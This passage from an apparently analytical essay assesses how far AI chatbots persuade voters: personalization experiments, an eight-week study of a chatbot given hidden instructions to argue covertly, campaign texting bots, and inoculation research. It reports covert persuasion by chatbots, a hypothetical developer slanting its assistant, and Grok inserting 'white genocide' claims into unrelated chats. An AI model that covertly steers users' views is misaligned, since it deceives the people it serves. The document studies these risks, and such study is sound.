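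The paper also reports that when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same finding as the 81.2% increase in odds, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about 81% higher than even odds. The 81.2% figure is easily misread as the share of people GPT-4 persuaded.

The headline result compares a personalized AI with humans, so it doesn't separate the effect of the personal data from the effect of using GPT-4. The 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reports that GPT-4 without the data also did better than humans, but by a smaller margin that could be due to chance. This suggests that the data helped, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between a statistically significant result and a non-significant one can itself be due to chance.

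In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues compared generic and personalized messages in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. For the personalized message, it received the person's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, city and state, party and ideology, and instructions not to mention any of these outright. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and the personalized message did no better than the generic one.

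Their experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more. The whole effect of a message is about 3 points, so a personalized message could be a third more persuasive and the experiments would still miss it. They also can't show what a profile adds to a conversation, because GPT-4 had the profile in both conversational conditions.

The Levers study filled this gap with a much larger sample. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data:

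- In the simplest, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's starting attitude, from 0 to 100, and their own written explanation of it.
- In another, the researchers trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with the participant's attitude, explanation and nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view and how important the issue was to them.
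- In the third, the reward model that picked the most promising reply at each turn had the same information.

Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 points to agreement with the political position (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with similar chatbots that lacked the data. No single method added more than 1 point. The effect is real, but it is only about a twentieth of the 9.4 points that the average conversation added. Instructing chatbots to concentrate on facts and evidence added over five times as much as personal data did.

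The chatbots without the personal data could still adapt to what the participant typed, so the 0.43 points measures what a profile adds to that adaptation, not the effect of the adaptation itself.

Hause Lin and colleagues' election experiments show how easy it is to overestimate the effect of personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) recounts that in three of those experiments the chatbots tailored their answers to participants' stated preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. Lin's team then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalized answers, and found no significant difference. Perhaps chatbots personalize more with open, engaged people, who are easier to persuade anyway.

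### Newer experiments

Work from 2026 has tested personalization outside political surveys, with mixed results. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written adverts for a travel article on Meta's platforms in the UK. The models were already dated, and their only information about the audience was whether an advert was for women, men, people aged 18–24 or people aged 55 and over. The models tailored the tone, added themes associated with the group, or highlighted the parts of the article most likely to interest it. The researchers compared these adverts with an untailored one and with an image without text, and measured likes, shares, comments and saves.

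None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect. Tailoring the tone seemed to reduce engagement among older adults, from 19% of those who saw the untailored advert to 14% of those who saw the tailored one. These figures can't isolate the effect of the wording, because Meta's system chose which people within each group saw each advert. Each version also reached only about 500 to 800 people, and liking an advert for a travel article is very different from changing a political view.

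In a separate test, El Fraihi and colleagues set no target audience and let Meta's system decide who saw each advert. An advert in a tone meant for women cut men's share of the audience from about 63% to 54%. But adverts with a tone or themes meant for older adults cut older adults' share from about 14% to 8%. A health agency that rewrites an advert to appeal to pensioners could therefore end up showing it mostly to other people.

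The strongest recent result in favour of personalization comes from a study of investment advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. In some conversations, the AI matched its communication style to the participant's personality, and in some it framed its arguments around the participant's demographics and values. The evidence and the recommendation stayed the same.

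Matching the style made no reliable difference. Framing the arguments around the person raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. Participants noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. The AI's ranking had nothing to do with the participant, so the AI was in effect presenting an arbitrary recommendation as though it suited them.

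Yazan and colleagues found the opposite. Their 407 participants read a fictional case in which experts recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a flood barrier, then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Some versions of the assistant were given the participant's hobbies and job or field of study, and used analogies from them to explain their points. Some used a warm tone, with praise and emojis. The plain, neutral assistant shifted confidence in the experts the most. Analogies and warmth each weakened the effect. Using both had more effect than using either alone, but no more than the plain version. In every condition, most of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

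The two studies may differ because they used different kinds of data. Someone's tolerance for risk gives them a reason to prefer one stock to another, but a hobby doesn't make a flood budget less trustworthy. This would fit case A, in which data helps only when it bears on the choice. But this explanation is a guess, since there is only one small experiment on each side. If it is right, personalization could matter more for a medical decision that depends on a patient's circumstances than for most political questions.

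### What months of chat history could add

Most of the profiles in these experiments were short. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year may have told it about their debts, their divorce and the arguments they find unconvincing, and may have come to trust it. A defender of the second premise can therefore fairly say that researchers have tested only a weak form of personalization. Argyle and colleagues suggest that messages might persuade people more if they drew on some hard-to-obtain piece of background information, or if contact were repeated.

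The evidence on richer data mostly weakens this defence. Going from one attribute to nine made no detectable difference to GPT-4's messages. In the Levers study, the chatbots gained less than a point from having people's own explanations of their views, which are surely among the most useful things a persuader could know. The light-bulb estimates suggest the opposite, but a list of 20 traits is still very different from a year of private conversations.

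Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to the situation people worry about. They had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations. Another's had a description of each person, drawn from an intake survey that covered their psychology, life events and hobbies and took a median of 26 minutes. A third group's chatbot started afresh each day.

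Over the five days, people changed how close they felt to the AI and how competent and useful they found it, mainly because of repeated contact, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which giving a chatbot access to past chats had no detectable effect on its appeal or on users' social and emotional health, but made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

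People may be more easily persuaded by a chatbot they see as a friend than by one they see as a tool, but neither trial tested whether the chatbot could change people's political views. Velez and colleagues tested this in an eight-week experiment and found very little effect, but eight weeks may be too short for people to develop the kind of trust they have in a companion.

The evidence supports a modest benefit from personal data in short conversations, but there is little evidence about long relationships. To measure the benefit there, researchers would have to give a persuasive chatbot months of a person's real chat history, withhold it from an otherwise identical chatbot, and compare how much each one changed people's opinions. They would also need to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the relationship. If people believe a familiar chatbot because they like it, deleting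 its records would not make it much less persuasive, and an authority could not match its persuasiveness by collecting records of its own.

### What a generic message can still achieve

The second premise is mostly wrong about personal data. In short political conversations, the data accounts for about half a point of a nine- or ten-point effect, so lacking it puts an authority at only a small disadvantage. The messages that GPT-4 wrote without a profile moved opinion by 6.2 points on average, and anyone could have sent the same text to a whole country.

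The premise is more plausible if "fitting the appeal" means replying to people. In the Levers study, GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, and the difference was about seven times the benefit of personal data, though answering objections may not account for all of it. An authority can answer the most common objections in advance, but it can't know which objection a particular reader has, or notice that an answer has failed to convince them.

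The weakness of personalization helps only authorities that can argue their case. A health agency can test several arguments for a vaccine, publish the best one, and expect it to work on most kinds of people, but an electoral commission that stays out of political disputes gains almost nothing.

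## Whether AI persuaders reach people outside experiments

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that persuasive conversations with AI reach enough people to matter. Most persuasion experiments can't test this, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues came much closer, because participants had a chatbot for everyday use and chose what to talk about.

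### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, so that it could stand in for ChatGPT or Claude. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips, which gave them time to get used to the chatbot and start trusting it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

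- 1,422 people got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- 1,106 people got the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

The researchers meant basic income to be an easy case, because few Americans have firm views on it and ordinary conversations about jobs, money or automation can lead to it. To avoid suspicion, they wrote hidden instructions that allowed only a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. They paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

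The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, in all three groups. This raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching 60% without these features would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

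The covert chatbot produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If support for a $1,500 monthly payment counts as a vote, the covert chatbot changed 1% of votes, which could easily be chance, compared with 21% for the open conversation.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

All three groups came from the same pool of people and answered the same questions about the same policy. The tenfold gap therefore can't come from an easier issue or a more persuadable sample, as it could if the two results came from separate studies. But the two kinds of persuasion also differed in how often people encountered the argument, how long it was, whether it was made openly, and how soon afterwards the researchers measured its effect.

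Most of the gap between 0.36 and 0.034 comes from how little the argument did when it reached people, and the rest from the 40% who never encountered it. Among people who received the argument because of their assignment, the effect was only about 0.07. That is a fivefold drop from 0.36, while the further drop to 0.034 is twofold. The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

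Length is one likely reason. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. Timing is another, since the survey followed the open conversation immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those who received it was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. (This comparison is weaker than the main result, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.)

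An earlier test on the same platform suggests that similar instructions work better when people set out to discuss the topic. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured social media or gave a balanced view. The favourable chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people rate the platform as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the study, but they were earning money for using it.

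### What the experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. That seems right for famous candidates, but it's less clear for an obscure ballot measure that a voter asks about directly, because the chatbot can then naturally give a long answer.

Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew, which is evidence against small nudges steadily adding up. But twelve weeks on a research platform is short compared with years of using one assistant, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. Those who trusted the platform at the start moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, though this difference could be due to chance. If trust does matter, a companion app that someone confides in every night could be much more persuasive than this platform, but the experiment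 had no such users.

It also tested a chatbot that people have to seek out. A network of AI-run social media accounts could post into people's feeds, reply to strangers, and make an unpopular view look common. Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media like this may be more cost-effective than chatbots. Finally, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a determined company could also train it to persuade or feed it slanted sources.

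### What it costs to persuade a voter

Outside an experiment, a campaign has to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding them in the US and compared the costs with those of a non-skippable YouTube advert. For each method, they divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person. In their first survey experiment, a video of a teacher arguing for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants and a chatbot arguing for the same policy each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later.

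| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Facebook or Instagram advert inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the published version of the study puts the cost of chatbots at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. This makes chatbots cheaper than the advert, assuming that a chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect in everyday life and the advert keeps 1%, the lowest of the experts' estimates. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the advert would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The advert is cheaper than all three chatbot methods if it keeps more than about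 2% of its survey effect.

The chatbot figures are also generous because the two social media methods count anyone who typed a single statement. Of the 102 people who did so for the $1 payment, only 73 typed a second. But the researchers used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are more persuasive. If a chatbot's lasting effect were 50% larger, the cheapest method would cost $32 instead of $48, still well above $7.

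Chen and colleagues conclude that adverts are easier to scale up because people have to opt in to talking to a chatbot. The survey panel has only about 110,000 active US users, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on social media, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two statements with the chatbot. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Even that may be too high, because the invitation came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

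By comparison, YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. The advert would win 21,000 votes if it kept 1% of its survey effect and about 290,000 if it kept 14%. At 1%, the advert and the invitation to chat win almost the same number of votes per person who sees them. The advert's advantage in scale therefore also depends on how much of its effect persists outside the survey.

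### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Three unsuccessful candidates in the 2024 presidential race offered voters chatbot avatars of themselves, according to a report from the Social Science Research Council. By the November 2026 midterms, campaigns had mostly switched to text messages, which let them start conversations with voters.

*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes how campaigns use AI to text voters. A person usually writes the first text, which is short and ends with a question. If the voter replies, an AI system takes over. Convos, one of the companies selling these systems, promises an answer within 30 seconds in any language. The chatbot also records what voters ask about, and the campaign uses these records to shape later messages. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it was about halfway to its goal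 of 100 for the year.

The best-documented case is from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, before the midterms. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The chatbot drew on Taylor's voting record and policy positions, and on election details that voters had asked about (Deseret News, 2026). More than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 responded, as Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot*. That is about 0.9%, the same share as in the university's social media test.

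Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. About 1% of contacts led to a conversation in all three attempts, which used two different channels.

If each of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, they won Taylor about 500 votes. If each had the 20-point effect that recent models have had immediately after a chat, they won her 2,000. She won by a wide margin, so neither number would have changed the result. Both may be too high, because people who reply to a text supporting Taylor may already favor her.

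Republican campaigns adopted AI faster than Democratic ones, and one Republican operative said AI agents would soon be phoning voters to persuade them, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI".

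Campaigns also tried to influence chatbots they don't control. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes them expanding brief policy blurbs into detailed positions and adding question-and-answer pages so that general-purpose chatbots would repeat the material. A campaign doesn't have to get a voter's attention this way, because the voter has already asked the question.

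Nobody knows how well any of this worked. The companies supply most of the figures, and their clients rarely want publicity. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to withhold the texts from a random group of voters and compare how the two groups voted.

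### Disapproval of AI outreach

Many voters dislike being contacted this way. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign from the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

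On seven-point scales, people rated AI outreach as less acceptable than human outreach, by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also rated the organization behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. Openly persuasive outreach did worse than informational outreach. The penalties for using AI and for persuading did not reinforce each other, contrary to what the researchers expected. In the UK, using AI made less difference on several measures when the aim was to persuade, perhaps because people already disliked the contact.

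However, using AI made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part. Knowing that they are talking to an AI also doesn't seem to protect people from being persuaded. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as human or as AI.

So disapproval seems to damage a campaign's reputation more than its ability to persuade. A candidate who needs goodwill has reason to be careful, especially since a chatbot may also make promises the campaign doesn't endorse (Bayar 2026, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*). Damage to reputation matters less to an outside group that will dissolve after the election, and hardly at all to a foreign government posing as someone else.

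These results come from people's reactions to a description. Average willingness to take part was near the middle of the scale, but only about one in a hundred of the texts discussed above led to a conversation. Stated willingness is therefore a poor guide to what people do when they receive a text.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon argues that getting people's attention is the main difficulty, and that changing an established view is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill". *Don't Panic Yet*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that people's social and economic circumstances affect their votes more than AI-generated content does.

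AI makes arguments easy to produce, but voters have no more time to read them. Jessica Alter, whose organization helps Democratic campaigns with technology, told Javaid that political texts used to work until campaigns overused them. One voter in Cleveland described getting up to five a day. If every campaign sends out a chatbot, the 1% response rate will probably fall for the same reason.

The best reply to Simon is that people already ask chatbots political questions, so a persuader who controls or influences the chatbot doesn't need to win their attention. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10–15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. That is at least ten times the share who answered the Wisconsin texts.

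Usage data suggests the habit is much less common. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026). Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. State primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. In late September, as the midterms approached, elections and voting still made up only 0.51% of US conversations, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

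The surveys and the usage data can both be right, because the surveys count people and the usage data count conversations. If half a percent of conversations are about politics, someone who has ten conversations a week will have one about politics roughly every 20 weeks. Many people may consult a chatbot about an election once or twice, when they are deciding how to vote.

A chatbot that answers political questions isn't necessarily designed to persuade. In a University of Toronto study described by Macdonald (2026), an informational chatbot improved people's knowledge of parties' positions on the issues they cared about by 13 percentage points, but had little effect on their party preference or voting intentions. The large assistants could become mass persuaders only if their developers slanted the answers or someone else slanted the sources.

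Suppose a developer did this, and its assistant reached 10% of voters with conversations as persuasive as those in the survey experiments, which moved attitudes by 10 points on a 100-point scale, with 40% of the effect remaining a month later. The average effect across all voters after a month would be 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.4 points, ten times the figure for the hypothetical chatbot that reached 1% of people. This is the most worrying version of the third premise, but it would be hard to hide because the assistant would have to argue one side at length in millions of conversations. In May 2025, users quickly noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

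Another reply is that small shifts can decide close elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. This is a good reason not to dismiss a 1% shift across all the users of a popular assistant, if the shift is real. It's a weaker argument about texting, because a 20-point effect on 1% of recipients comes to 0.2 percentage points, and the other side can send texts too. Many other things, including an ordinary advert, could also decide a race that close.

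The third premise is therefore mostly false for the chatbots that campaigns run themselves. The assistants people already use do have an audience, but there is no good evidence that anyone is using them to persuade people on a large scale.

### Official campaigns need attention too

Simon's argument applies equally to public authorities. A health agency that texted a million people an invitation to discuss vaccines with its chatbot might also get about 10,000 conversations. It might get more, because people may trust it more than a political group, or fewer, because there is no election to create urgency. Its adverts, like a campaign's, would lose most of their measured effect outside a survey. An authority that expects voters to ignore persuasive chatbots can't assume that they will pay attention to its own warnings.

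Authorities are also losing some of the attention they used to get by default. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that Americans now routinely ask AI platforms how to register or where to vote, questions they might once have put to an election office. An official correction on a website can still reach those people if the chatbot retrieves and repeats it, so election offices have the same reason as campaigns to publish clear, detailed answers.

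A general warning is also inefficient when AI persuaders reach few people. The Wisconsin texts went to 1.1 million people, and 10,000 answered. An election body that didn't know who those 10,000 were would have had to warn all 1.1 million to protect them.

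## What inoculation is and what it does in controlled tests

An authority can try to make people harder to persuade before they talk to a chatbot, and inoculation is one of the best-established ways of doing so. That makes it a fair first test of the fourth premise, that generic official messages are too weak, too brief or too badly delivered to offset AI persuasion. Controlled experiments guarantee delivery, so they mainly test whether the messages are too weak.

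### How inoculation is supposed to work

In McGuire's analogy with vaccination, a weakened argument takes the place of the weakened virus. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes it as a challenge that won't change someone's position but will make them think more critically. The process has four steps:

1. A warning makes people feel that someone may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to defend their views. Psychologists call this feeling threat.
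2. They meet a weakened attack, such as a mild or obviously silly version of a misleading argument.
3. They learn what is wrong with it.
4. They practise arguing back, so that they can do it alone when they meet the full-strength version.

In one study, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change. They then gave participants facts and arguments against the misinformation before showing it to them.

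That was issue-based inoculation, which prepares people for particular claims. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize a trick that can be used on any topic. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about five such tricks: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of their argument. All the examples are fictitious, humorous and non-political, and one comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*. An election body that has to look neutral can use material like this more easily than a rebuttal of one party's claims.

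Inoculation can also be passive, where people read or watch the refutation, or active, where they produce some of the material themselves. For instance, players of the online game Bad News invent misinformation and spread it on a simulated social network. Active inoculation gives people more practice, but an advert can only deliver the passive kind.

Issue-based inoculation is probably stronger than technique-based inoculation where an authority can use it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found larger effects for inoculation against specific content than against techniques. However, *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* found no significant difference between videos that rebutted false facts, videos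 that exposed rhetorical strategies, and videos that did both. People who saw any of them were better at identifying misinformation and more willing to get vaccinated than people who saw a control video. The three scripts may have been too similar to produce a detectable difference.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a campaign raises the share of misleading posts that people correctly identify from 60% to 70%. This is an improvement only if they don't also start calling more sound posts misleading. Signal detection theory distinguishes between getting better at telling the two kinds of post apart and becoming more inclined to call any post misleading. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static.

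Let H be the share of misleading items that someone calls misleading, and F the share of sound items that they call misleading. Discrimination (d′) and bias (c) are then:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(30%) is about −0.52. A higher d′ means someone is better at telling the two kinds of item apart. A lower c means they are more inclined to call any item misleading.

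| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After, with better discrimination | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After, with more suspicion | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

In the last row, people catch more misleading posts only because they distrust everything more. (Bias also changes a little in the middle row, because c is zero when someone makes both kinds of error equally often, here 30% of the time.)

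A researcher who asks only about misleading posts would see the same 10-point gain in both cases, and many studies have this limitation. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it, so it can't show whether people also lost trust in sound content. In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 of the 42 studies report ratings of misinformation, but only 12 report how well people told it from real information. The average improvement in that ability was modest, about 0.20 standard deviations.

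Many studies subtract the average rating of one kind of post, misleading or sound, from the average rating of the other. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that the result also depends on bias, the overall tendency to call posts misleading. For example, someone who calls 90% of misleading posts and 69% of sound ones misleading has about the same ability to tell them apart (d′) as someone with rates of 60% and 30%. Yet subtraction gives the first person a score of 21 points and the second 30.

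### Two meta-analyses that disagree

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied signal detection theory to earlier studies of inoculation games. As Stafford recounts, they found that players had become more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true news from false news. A second team reached the same conclusion a year later with new data.

Proponents of inoculation replied with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable information from misinformation, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall.

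*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several interventions at once through the control groups they share. Across 30 experiments and a reported sample of 30,530, inoculation did not make people better at telling true information from false, but it did make them more likely to judge information false. The same was true of media literacy training and writing letters to elders. Only financial incentives improved people's ability to tell true from false without making them more suspicious.

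The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the network meta-analysis has little data on inoculation. According to its supplement, the main analysis included 19,260 people, of whom 729 received inoculation and 5,015 received media literacy training. The figure of 30,530 comes from an extended dataset that adds pretests and follow-ups.

The estimate is imprecise because the study had so few people. Inoculation changed discrimination by 0.002, with an interval from −0.127 to 0.144. In the worked example, a gain of 0.14 would mean catching 65% of misleading posts instead of 60%, with no extra false alarms, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. Inoculation increased suspicion by 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. In the same example, an increase of 0.10 would raise the share of misleading posts caught from 60% to about 64%, and the false alarm rate from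 30% to about 34%.

The network meta-analysis's handling of midpoint ratings may also have affected its results. To get clear true-or-false judgements, it treated these ratings as missing and dropped participants with missing values. Overall, it lost 27.68% of its participants. A separate check limited to studies whose scales had no midpoint contained no inoculation data, so the rule probably affected every inoculation study in the main analysis. If inoculation makes people less likely to choose the midpoint, dropping those who chose it would make the inoculated and control groups no longer comparable.

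The network meta-analysis groups inoculation with media literacy and other approaches in its headline conclusion, but it also estimated each one's effect separately, so pooling different interventions explains less.

The weakness of the other meta-analysis, by Simchon and colleagues, is that it includes only experiments from their own research group, as Stafford points out. If those 33 experiments share a flaw, such as misleading posts that are unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling them doesn't remove it. People could learn to spot the researchers' idea of misinformation without getting better at spotting real misinformation.

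Inoculation probably makes people slightly better at telling reliable posts from unreliable ones, at least with the kind of posts researchers write for these tests. It is less clear whether it also makes them more suspicious in general. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports some evidence that it need not. In an exploratory analysis, one of the inoculations tested made people 0.11 standard deviations better at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action, without meaningfully changing how well they judged true ones.

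### Three videos in 12 EU countries

*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for an election body. The study used videos from a Google-backed advertising campaign for the 2024 European elections and included 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Each video covered one technique: scapegoating, decontextualization (leaving out essential context) or discrediting (attacking an opponent personally). The full versions lasted 50 seconds, and participants in France, Germany and Italy could also be shown 20-second versions. The control group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career.

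Participants then judged short statements and headlines. For each topic, they saw either a manipulative item, such as "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!", or a sound one, such as a statistic on how many people have a shopping addiction. They rated from 1 to 7 how manipulative each item was and chose the technique it used from a list that included "None of the above". The table gives the effects of the 50-second videos in standard deviations.

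| | Scapegoating | Decontextualization | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating manipulative items as manipulative | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Rating sound items as manipulative | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Naming the technique in manipulative items | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Choosing "None of the above" for sound items | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 |

The effects are encouraging but tiny. People rated manipulative items about a fifth of a point higher on the seven-point scale, and their ratings of sound items didn't change. Of the 20-second videos, only the one on discrediting detectably changed how well people's ratings separated manipulative items from sound ones.

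Suspicion accounts for part of the more impressive gain in naming techniques. After the scapegoating video, people correctly labelled roughly 14 percentage points more of the manipulative items, but they also wrongly found a technique in roughly 8 percentage points more of the sound ones. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar wrong options in the answer list may have confused people, or that viewers became so alert to manipulation that they applied their new labels to harmless content.

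The paper's largest effect, 0.38 standard deviations for "technique discernment", is misleading. The researchers calculated this score by subtracting the percentage of sound items people judged correctly from the percentage of manipulative items they judged correctly, so it rises when people become more suspicious of every item. For example, someone who judges 60% of manipulative items and 70% of sound items correctly scores −10. If they got better at spotting manipulative items and judged 70% of each kind correctly, their score would rise to 0. If they instead became more suspicious of everything, and judged 70% of manipulative items but only 60% of sound items correctly, it would rise to 10. The effects on the two kinds of item are informative separately, but the combined score is not evidence of better discernment.

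The videos also made people more willing to share sound items, but only the 50-second decontextualization video made them less willing to share manipulative ones. The 50-second scapegoating video made them slightly more willing to share manipulative items. Biddlestone and colleagues think the videos may have encouraged sharing in general. The videos would therefore do little to help a campaign slow the spread of misleading content.

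When the researchers analysed the countries separately, ratings improved in only five of them: Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland. Some national samples had only about 550 people divided among four groups, so the analysis could easily have missed a small effect. Age may be another reason for the weak results. The network meta-analysis found that inoculation improved discrimination less among people over 50 than among people under 30, although with 729 inoculated participants this evidence is only tentative. Older people vote more, so an election body can't neglect them.

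Some of these figures may still be too high for everyday life, where an advert's viewers include people who aren't paying attention. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, nearly 30% of respondents on average, and one of the checks came straight after the video.

### How quickly it wears off

In the meta-analysis of 42 inoculation studies, 35 measured only the immediate effect. Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested the Bad News game, a text about climate science and a video about emotional language, and gave some participants a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives effects in standard deviations, compared with people who received no inoculation.

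| | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | None detected | None detected |
| Short video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44 |

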